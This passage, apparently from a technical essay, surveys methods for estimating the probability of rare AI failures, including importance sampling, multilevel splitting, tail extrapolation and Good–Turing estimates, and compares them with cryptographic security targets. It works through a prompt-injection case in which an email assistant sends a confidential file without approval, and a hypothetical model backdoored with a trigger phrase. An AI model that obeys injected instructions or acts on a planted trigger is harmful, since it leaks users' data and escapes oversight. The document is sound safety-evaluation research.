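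Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves more generally that if a proposal is proportional to the target distribution on one region and zero elsewhere, the effective sample size is at its maximum, however little of the target's probability that region holds. In a numerical test with eight separate clusters, a sampler that reproduced one of them scored about 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. Trained samplers that had settled on two of the eight clusters scored above 90% while missing at least 78%. Effective sample size does detect proposals that reach every cluster in the wrong proportions, because their weights are unequal.

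If the target has a smooth formula, Xu also suggests searching for missing clusters from many random starting points. The search cleared 16 of 60 trial runs, and in 15 of those the estimate of the missing probability was accurate to within one percentage point. But Xu proves that no such search can certify that nothing is missing, because after any finite number of queries there could still be another cluster that all of them missed.

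Drawing some plain samples from the original model as well gives partial protection against failures that the proposal misses. In the example, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies about one failure in a million plain samples, but the model would actually produce about ten, which should make the tester suspicious. This check takes a thousand times as many samples as the original 1,000, and it can only detect missed failures with a combined probability of at least a few in a million.

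### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting, which needs no proposal distribution, breaks a rare event into stages, each fairly common among the runs that reached the previous stage. The probability of the event is the product of the stages' conditional probabilities.

For example, an attacker might send an email assistant an attachment with an injection that asks for a confidential file. The assistant opens the attachment in 1 run out of 10. When it has opened the attachment, it drafts a reply to the attacker 1 time in 20. When it has drafted the reply, it attaches the file 1 time in 50, and when it has attached the file, it sends the email without asking for approval 1 time in 100. The probability that the attack succeeds is

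1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶

To estimate this, a tester starts 10,000 runs and saves the state of the roughly 1,000 that open the attachment. Each of the next 10,000 runs starts from one of these saved states, chosen at random, and about 500 of them reach the draft reply. Two more rounds of 10,000 runs give about 200 runs with the file attached and then about 100 sent emails. Multiplying the four observed shares gives an estimate with a relative error of about 13%, from 40,000 runs, most of them partial. Plain sampling would need about 57 million runs to reach the same relative error.

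The figure of 13% assumes that the saved states at each stage are equally likely to lead to the file being sent. If only one of the 200 runs with the file attached has any real chance of sending it, the last round's success rate depends on how many runs start from that state, and the error is much larger. The stages can also leave out routes to the same failure. If the assistant sometimes sends the file because of an instruction in the subject line, without opening the attachment, those runs stop counting after the first stage.

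In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a version of splitting that also keeps sampling responses that seem less likely to fail. The original model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at fixed points. At each pause, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, based on the model's internal activations. It then copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

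Suppose 1,000 partial responses start with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them look suspicious. After the adjustment, there are 500 suspicious responses with a weight of 0.00002 each and 500 ordinary responses with a weight of 0.00198 each. Half of the remaining effort now goes to responses that carry 1% of the probability. Each failure adds 0.00002 to the estimate if it comes from the suspicious group and 0.00198 if it comes from the ordinary group.

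Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. A bad grouping makes it less precise, and rare failures that look ordinary at first are still easy to miss. If every ordinary response has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning into a failure, 99.5% of tests will contain none of these failures, and a test that contains one will give an estimate of their probability that is about 200 times too high. Because every token comes from the original model, the same responses still give an unbiased estimate if the tester later changes the definition of failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may hardly ever produce the new failures.

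### Small transformers and random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was the first systematic comparison of such methods on language models. Wu and Hilton studied three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top prediction for the next token would be one particular token when the input string was drawn at random from one of eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or common English words. For each distribution and model, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured beforehand with more than four billion random inputs.

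Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per target, which was usually too few for plain sampling to find an input that produced the target token. Two methods used importance sampling, with proposals that favoured inputs likely to produce that token. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. The importance sampling methods performed best, and all four beat plain sampling, though one of the extrapolation methods did so only barely.

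Importance sampling has the weakness that it must find an input that works, and when the search finds none, the estimate is zero. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an extreme example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would fail completely. Yet the probability of any one output is easy to work out by treating the hash function as random.

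Wu and Hilton also point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the ratios p(x)/q(x). The tester can do this for a program that draws its attacks from a known distribution, but not for the people who took part in hackmyclaw, because nobody knows the probability that a given person would write a given email.

### Harmful answers to fixed requests

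*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) fixes the input and studies the randomness in the model's response, which is the first of the three sources of chance in a red-team test. It begins with a large experiment in plain sampling. The team sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models that had been through safety training. They took one response with the model always choosing its likeliest next token, and then 10,000 random responses to each request. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

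| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 would have looked almost as safe as Olmo 3, and not meaningfully safer than Llama 3.1, in a test with one response per request. With 10,000 responses, Llama 3.1 gives a harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

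False alarms by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo 3 is evidence against an error rate that high. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, their rate for Olmo 3 could not be much above one in 50,000 responses. The judge might still make more mistakes on the other models.

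Angell and colleagues then estimated the failure probability for each request by importance sampling, using versions of the models that were more likely to fail. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from the 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples. It also worked on two milder problems, flattery and made-up facts, and saved the most samples where these were rarest.

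This check covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 plain samples, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in those samples. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁴, the comparison is rough, because a single failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with any probability from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. No plain test could confirm an estimate that low, and it could also come from a proposal that misses the main kind of failure. The team had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. The worst rewording of this request had an estimated failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³ on Phi-4. On Qwen2.5, the estimate rose from zero to 14%. The high estimates are easier to trust because plain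 sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

### The cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to ARC's small transformers and random inputs. They fitted a distribution to the activations just before the model's final layer and drew artificial activations from it, rather than searching for input strings. They scored each set of activations by the target token's lead over its closest rival, which is negative when another token is ahead. At each stage, the method discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest, and varies the copies at random, until the target token is ahead. Activations change smoothly, unlike text, so the method can approach a rare event gradually and seldom returns an estimate of zero.

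The method's performance depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty of R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. Under this rule, an estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. For errors of a factor of 100, the penalties are 3.6 and 94. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first applied a correction to every method's estimates. They fitted this correction using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

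Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both were penalized about equally, splitting beat all of ARC's methods on two of the three models and roughly tied with the better extrapolation method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, that extrapolation method did best because it mostly overestimated. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

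An underestimate can lead a developer to release a system with a serious weakness, while an overestimate wastes money on further checks. This is a reason to prefer a method that mostly errs too high, even if it is less accurate overall. But testers have to learn which way a method errs from tests where the true probability is known, because they can't tell from a single estimate whether it is too high or too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation, not certification. The fitted distribution may have the wrong shape in the tail, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any text a user could type.

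### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events in the output of GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They used more than 300 events, the rarest with probabilities near 10⁻⁹. In most cases, the event was that a certain token appeared somewhere in the continuation of a short prompt such as "Once upon a time". These events are harmless, but the estimates can be checked accurately because the model calculates the target token's probability at every step. Each ordinary response therefore contributes to the reference figure, even when the token never appears.

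On GPT-2 Small, with 50-token responses and event probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, plain sampling needed about 92 million samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Importance sampling needed about 1,100, plus 38,400 to train the proposal distribution. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient in total computing time, including training.

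The estimates were still rough. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, and 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude. So for a typical event, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. A tester could tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶ this way, but not reliably from 10⁻⁸.

More complicated events gave smaller savings. The table has four events from a smaller experiment with GPT-2 Small, in which three words had to appear within ten tokens. It shows the samples that each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten:

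| Words | Probability | Plain samples | Importance samples, after training | Overall saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| a, the, king (in order) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

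For the first event, training the proposal made importance sampling take about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. Importance sampling began to take less compute than plain sampling at event probabilities of around 3 × 10⁻⁵. The last two rows use the same three words. Allowing any order makes the event about three times as common, but importance sampling needs more samples because the proposal has to cover every order in roughly the right proportions. An AI agent can usually take a harmful action in many more ways than three words can be arranged.

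Yang and colleagues also found that relative squared error, a common measure of accuracy, can hide bad estimates. An estimate ten times too high has a penalty of 81, while an estimate of zero has a penalty of only 1. The worst estimates in their data were for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and they were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet by squared error, importance sampling improved on plain sampling more for this token than for any other event. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in factors of ten and treated an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

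Results on Gemma-2 were good but mostly worse than on GPT-2 Small, with larger errors at 128 samples. Yang and colleagues had to limit model size because repeating the estimates hundreds of times took so much computing, and today's leading models are far larger than either of these. It is unknown whether the savings carry over to an agent that writes thousands of tokens.

### Use on prompt injections

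A developer could apply these methods to one injection in one scenario. Importance sampling needs the probability of each token under both the original model and the proposal. In these studies, all the proposals for fixed prompts came from changing the inner workings of a model whose weights were available. Outside red-teamers who see only a system's replies have neither the token probabilities nor the weights. Liu's splitting method doesn't use ratios of these probabilities, but it still reads the model's activations.

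An agent's task also includes text that the model did not write, such as search results and replies from the user. If that text comes from the same source whichever model is running, its probability appears in both p and q and cancels, so the weight depends only on the model's own tokens. Angell and colleagues describe this extension to longer conversations, but they tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

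The judge has to be far more accurate than in ordinary testing. In the example where μ is 10⁻⁶ and the proposal fails 10% of the time, the other 90% of responses are mostly ordinary, with an average weight of about 1.1. Wrongly flagging one of them adds about 0.0011 to the estimate, which makes the estimate more than 1,000 times too high. Testers can find such a mistake by reading the flagged responses with the largest weights.

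The result would also hold only for the input the tester specified. Suppose a developer estimates that an injection on a web page works with probability 10⁻⁶. If a million agents read the page, the expected number of successful attacks is one, which is useful to know and hard to learn from plain testing. But the estimate may no longer apply if the attacker edits the page. On Phi-4, harmless rewording changed one estimate by a factor of about 300 million, and an attacker would look for wording that raises the probability.

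None of these methods samples from an adaptive attacker, so even a very accurate estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a fixed input gives no upper bound on the worst-case probability. Averaging over a distribution of injections, as Wu and Hilton did with random strings, does not solve this problem, because the tester has to fix the distribution before the test.

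## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Testers can use extrapolation to estimate the probability of a rare failure without observing one. They measure failure rates where failures are frequent enough to count, fit a curve to those rates, and extend the curve to rarer failures. Hydrologists estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of river records in the same way.

Extrapolation can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but it adds a new source of error because the curve may change shape beyond the measured points. More samples make those points more accurate but don't show whether the curve continues in the same way. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that a power law fitted to small numbers of jailbreak attempts diverges from the data at larger numbers, while a different curve fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted the results for 10,000.

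### The worst query in a larger sample

A developer might test 1,000 queries, see no failures, and expect 100,000 queries after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst of the 100,000 will be. The method starts with each tested query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a prompt-injection test, the query would be an email or web page containing an injection. A query that has produced only refusals can still have an elicitation probability above zero, so these probabilities measure how close the tested queries came to failing.

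The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. It then relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value follows one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the share of queries scoring above s falls exponentially once s is large:

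ln(share above s) = b − as

They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score roughly at the level that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives that score, and reversing the conversion gives the forecast probability Q(n):

s(n) = (ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−e^(−s(n)))

So −ln Q(n) shrinks by a fixed proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁹. The exponent falls by a tenth in size, from 10 to 9, so the forecast is 8.1 for 10,000 queries and 7.3 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

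Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more, at most about 1,000 times as many. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

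The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten. The alternative method fits a normal curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

| Forecast quantity | Error, ten highest scores | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
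| Chance that any response contains the harmful sentence | 19 times | 330 times |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error, a factor of 47, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve, so its errors are more often on the cautious side.

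In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues took at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no tested query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecasts were right about this 75% of the time. These elicitation probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred responses, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be for much smaller ones.

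The method can also help decide whether to use a cheap or an expensive model for writing attacks on a fixed budget. Its forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A wrong choice wastes some computing power, which is much less serious than releasing an unsafe system.

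Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three factors of ten. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six, although they suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They acknowledge that fitting to ten scores makes the result sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the true tail. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so their forecasts don't cover an adaptive attacker.

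### Forecasts for new wordings

Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They had 7,725 queries, made by rewording each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, and used a random 30% to make forecasts about the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is

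1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if 1 query in 1,000 exceeds 10%, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 new queries will. The forecasts matched the held-out queries well at various thresholds.

Angell and colleagues ran an easier test than Jones and colleagues did. They took F directly from the measured queries without fitting a tail, so their forecast is zero for any threshold above the highest measured value, however large n is. The new queries were also similar to the measured ones. With 25 rewordings per request and a random split, almost every request would have had some rewordings in the measured 30%. The result supports forecasting for more queries like those measured, but it does not test extrapolation beyond the highest measured value.

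### Blending a model with a less safe version

In May 2026, two researchers proposed a method that extrapolates between two versions of a model. They used the small open model Qwen 3 4B and a copy that rarely refuses, because its makers had removed the internal signal behind refusals. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a numerical score. The blended model uses

α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (altered model's score)

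Setting α to 1 gives the original model, and setting it to 0 gives the altered one. The tester starts near the original model and lowers α in steps of 0.05 until at least half of the responses to a harmful request comply, then raises α, measuring the compliance rate at each step, until no response complies. Over this range, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, so the tester extends the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line gives 10⁻⁵ for the original model.

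The method's inventors describe the linear relation between α and the logarithm of the compliance probability as empirical, and warn that it may break in other settings. A simplified case gives some reason to expect it. If compliance depended on one choice between two tokens, the logarithm of the odds would be exactly linear in α, and for small probabilities this is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability. The argument does not carry over to real responses, which involve hundreds of choices.

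In a reported test, blending matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. The score depended only on how the method ranked the requests, so it would have been the same if every estimate had been 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and not necessarily to measuring how risky they are.

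One commenter objected that the original model might fail in ways that the altered model does not. Suppose the example above also includes a second kind of failure, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ at every α. The measured rates become 10.01% and 1.01%, which no test of practical size could distinguish from 10% and 1%. The line still gives about 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times that estimate. Importance sampling can miss the same failure, but its estimate approaches the truth as samples accumulate, provided the proposal can produce that failure at all. More samples at the same values of α would only make the tester more confident in the wrong extrapolated estimate.

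### Attacks of a kind not yet seen

Red-teamers who fix every weakness they find need to know how likely the next attack is to exploit a new one. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimate of the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once)/n

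If a kind of attack turns up with probability q in each attempt, the chance that it first turns up on attempt n + 1 is q(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that it turns up exactly once in the first n attempts is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression when q is small. Summing over all kinds shows that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is on average very close to the probability that the next attempt turns up a new kind.

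Suppose red-teamers draw 2,000 injections at random from a large pool and 60 succeed. Each of the 60 exploits one of 12 weaknesses, and five of those weaknesses appear only once. The estimated probability that the next injection exploits a new weakness is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. If the developers fix all 12 weaknesses without creating others, the success rate should fall from 3% to about 0.25%, and 10,000 more injections from the pool should produce about 25 successes.

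The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. For the 2,000 injections in the example, the bound limits the error to less than 11.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 points at the same confidence would take about 26 million injections. The actual error is usually much smaller, but a developer who wants a guarantee needs enough injections to cover the worst case.

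The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the red-teamers decide that the five one-off successes are all variations on hidden text, they have one kind seen five times, and the estimate drops from 0.25% to zero. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as a new kind if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. They also replace the estimate with an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their limit was tighter than a conventional one that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Their limit requires independent tasks drawn from the expected use of the system, or from a distribution that differs from it in a known way, and attackers are unlikely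 to choose their emails like that.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

If no attack succeeds, there are no kinds of success to count, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Software testers have a way around this when they search for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's search for new species, where a species can be a part of the program's code as well as a bug. The chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug is called the residual risk. If any such bug would show up as new behaviour, the residual risk is at most the chance that the next input produces new behaviour.

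Suppose a million random inputs cause no crash, and 40 routes through the code have each occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new route is then about 4 in 100,000, and the chance of a crash should be no higher. The rule of three gives a tighter limit from the same inputs, 3 in a million. Counting routes is still useful because it shows whether testing is still finding new behaviour.

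Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual count overstates the risk when one input reaches many new parts of the code. In their example, the 100th run of a program reaches about 1,000 new parts, and the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to more than 10. They instead count the runs that reach at least one part no other run reached, which gives 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth of what it was. On four programs with known bugs, it still overestimated the risk of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350.

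Testers could count an AI agent's sequences of tool calls in the same way, but the assumption that failures look new is less likely to hold. A hijacked email assistant might search the inbox and send a message, just as it does for its owner.

Adaptive search creates a more dangerous error because it makes the estimates too low. Many modern fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and modify it to generate further inputs, so the chance of reaching a particular bug rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the risk in such a search. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

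Correcting for this is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested an estimator that allows for adaptation by using only the inputs generated since the last useful discovery. Its estimates were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs, and about 2,600 times too low on average. Two other estimators, which make a separate estimate for each saved input, were on average about 70 and 33 times too high. For the database program SQLite, the average chance of reaching new code was about 0.01% with random inputs and 9.6% with adaptive search, so an estimate from one kind of search would be far off for the other.

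Even a good estimate applies only to searches like the one that produced it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits such estimates to attackers with similar or fewer resources, using a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The same limit applies to estimates from red-teaming AI systems.

### Two models with the same curve

Suppose two models, A and B, are identical except that B has a hidden trigger phrase that makes it obey any instruction that follows. Someone could have planted the phrase by tampering with the training data. The phrase appears by chance in one query in a billion. For every other query, both models have the elicitation probabilities from the earlier example, where the exponent falls by a tenth with each tenfold increase in queries.

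| Queries | Forecast for the worst query, either model | Chance that the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 63% |

A tester who measures 1,000 queries will almost certainly get the same ten highest scores for both models, and so will fit the same line and make the same forecast. The forecast for a billion queries may be right for model A, but model B's worst query will more likely than not contain the trigger and succeed every time, in which case the forecast is about 60,000 times too low.

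The quality of the fit can't distinguish the two models, because it measures how far the curve is from the measured points, and those points are the same for both. Checking the forecast against 100,000 further queries, as Jones and colleagues did, would not help either. Both models would pass with the same score 99.99% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence against a trigger.

Extreme-value theory does not prevent this problem, because its theorem describes samples that grow without limit and does not specify how large a sample must be before the limiting form applies. For model B, the behaviour of the worst query changes at around a billion queries, and the first thousand show no sign of the change. Blending fails because the two models and their altered copies can give the same responses at every α if the harmful request in the test does not contain the trigger.

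Good–Turing estimation does better when queries are random. The trigger adds only 10⁻⁹ to the chance that a random query produces a new kind of failure, so an estimate that is accurate for model A is also accurate for model B. But an attacker who knows the trigger phrase can put it in every email, so their queries are not random.

Finding the trigger would require different evidence, such as from examining the training data or deliberately searching for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can mislead by turning up failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, and can miss real ones if they cover the wrong inputs or stop too soon.

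## Cryptographic targets and failures too rare to test

Cryptographers routinely work with probabilities far below one in a billion, but they do not get these figures by counting failed attacks. Aircraft engineers wanted a much less extreme figure for their software and found that no practical amount of testing could establish it. Someone used to cryptographers' figures might nevertheless expect the same of an AI system's defences.

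### Negligible probability and the security parameter

The designer of a cipher can make it harder to break by raising the security parameter n, often the length of the secret key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a single random guess at an n-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A probability f(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial, meaning that for every constant c, f(n) is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

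The guessing probability 2⁻ⁿ is negligible because it eventually falls below every inverse power of n and stays there. For example, it is above 1/n¹⁰ at n = 50 but below it from n = 59 onwards. A probability of 1/n¹⁰ is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n¹¹.

The definition uses polynomials because cryptographers usually consider an attack practical if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. If each try succeeds with probability 1/n¹⁰, an attacker who makes n¹⁰ independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each try has a negligible chance, the chance of at least one success stays negligible after any polynomial number of tries.

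Negligibility describes how a probability changes as the key length n grows, so a single measured rate is neither negligible nor non-negligible. At n = 128, the non-negligible function 1/n¹⁰ is about 1 in 10²¹, while the negligible function 2^(−n/100) is still 41%. Even rates measured at a hundred key lengths would not show whether the probability is negligible, because the definition allows any finite number of exceptions.

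The term therefore describes a family of systems, one for each value of n, whereas a red team tests a single system. Language models have no known setting that lowers the success probability of prompt injections by a predictable factor each time the developer raises it, so there is no n to put into the definition.

### Testing down to 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻¹²⁸

A cipher in use has a fixed key length, so cryptographers also set concrete targets, which are a fairer comparison for a red-team result. Two common targets are 2⁻⁴⁰, about 1 in 1.1 trillion, and 2⁻¹²⁸, about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Designers often accept 2⁻⁴⁰ for failures that an attacker cannot make more likely with extra computing power, such as cheating undetected in a protocol that allows only one try. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first attempt is 2⁻¹²⁸.

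For attacks that do improve with computing power, a cryptographic target limits the probability of success for a given amount of computation. Someone who can try 2⁸⁰ different 128-bit keys will find the right one with probability 2⁻⁴⁸. A red team's success rate per attempt doesn't specify how much computation the attacker can use.

By the rule of three, a clean test needs about 3.3 × 10¹² independent attempts to support an upper limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ and about 10³⁹ to support 2⁻¹²⁸. The table converts these numbers into money, at the hackmyclaw challenge's cost of about 8 cents an attempt, and into time at two speeds:

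| Target | Attempts, all failing | Cost | At 1,000 a second | At a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹¹ (about 1 in 2,000) | 6,100 | $510 | 6 seconds | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) | 3.1 million | $260,000 | 52 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹² | $275 billion | 104 years | 38 days |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 1.0 × 10³⁹ | $8 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ years | 3 × 10²⁵ years |

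The first row is roughly what hackmyclaw achieved. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts needed, so reaching 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 29 more doublings. For that test to cost a million dollars, each attempt would have to cost about 0.00003 cents. Cheaper computing makes no practical difference for 2⁻¹²⁸, because the time in the table's last entry is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the age of the universe.

Judge error, like money and time, is an obstacle to testing for a success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. A judge that wrongly flagged one failed attempt in a billion would record about 3,300 false successes in a test of 3.3 trillion attempts.

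### Where cryptographers get their figures

If a computer chooses a key uniformly at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a blind guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right, however the attacker chooses it. This calculation doesn't establish that an attacker can do no better than guess. For many schemes, cryptographers support that further claim with a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

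For example, in an encryption scheme based on work that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the public key is a large number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Reading the message without the primes means finding a square root of that remainder.

An attacker who has a method for finding such roots can use it to factor N. If N is 77, for example, the attacker can pick a random number, say 10, whose square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and then use the method to find a square root of 23. There are four possible answers, 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the method has no way to determine from 23 which one the attacker picked. If the answer is 32, its difference from 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The answer 45 gives the factor 7 in the same way. The answers 10 and 67 don't give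 a factor, so the procedure works half the time.

So if the attacker's method succeeds with probability ε, the factoring procedure succeeds with probability ε/2. If nobody with a certain amount of computing power can factor N with probability above δ, then nobody with about the same power can recover a random message with probability above 2δ. This argument does not depend on how the attacker's method works, so it gives a worst-case guarantee that red-teaming cannot, covering even methods that no one has invented yet.

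The guarantee depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Rabin's basic scheme fails completely if an attacker can get the key's owner to decrypt messages the attacker chose, because the replies reveal square roots that let the attacker factor N. Proofs for modern schemes therefore define which requests an attacker may make. These proofs do not cover an attacker who steals the key from a computer's memory.

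Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but cryptographers believe it is hard for ordinary computers because people have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. Some ciphers have no proof linking their security to a problem like factoring. Confidence in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, comes directly from years of failed attacks on it.

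This resembles red-teaming, and applying the rule of three to those failures would not give a figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ either. But cryptanalysts, unlike red-teamers, study a short, public, exact specification that stays the same for decades and can measure partial progress. For example, AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES and another that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but neither attack affected systems in use.

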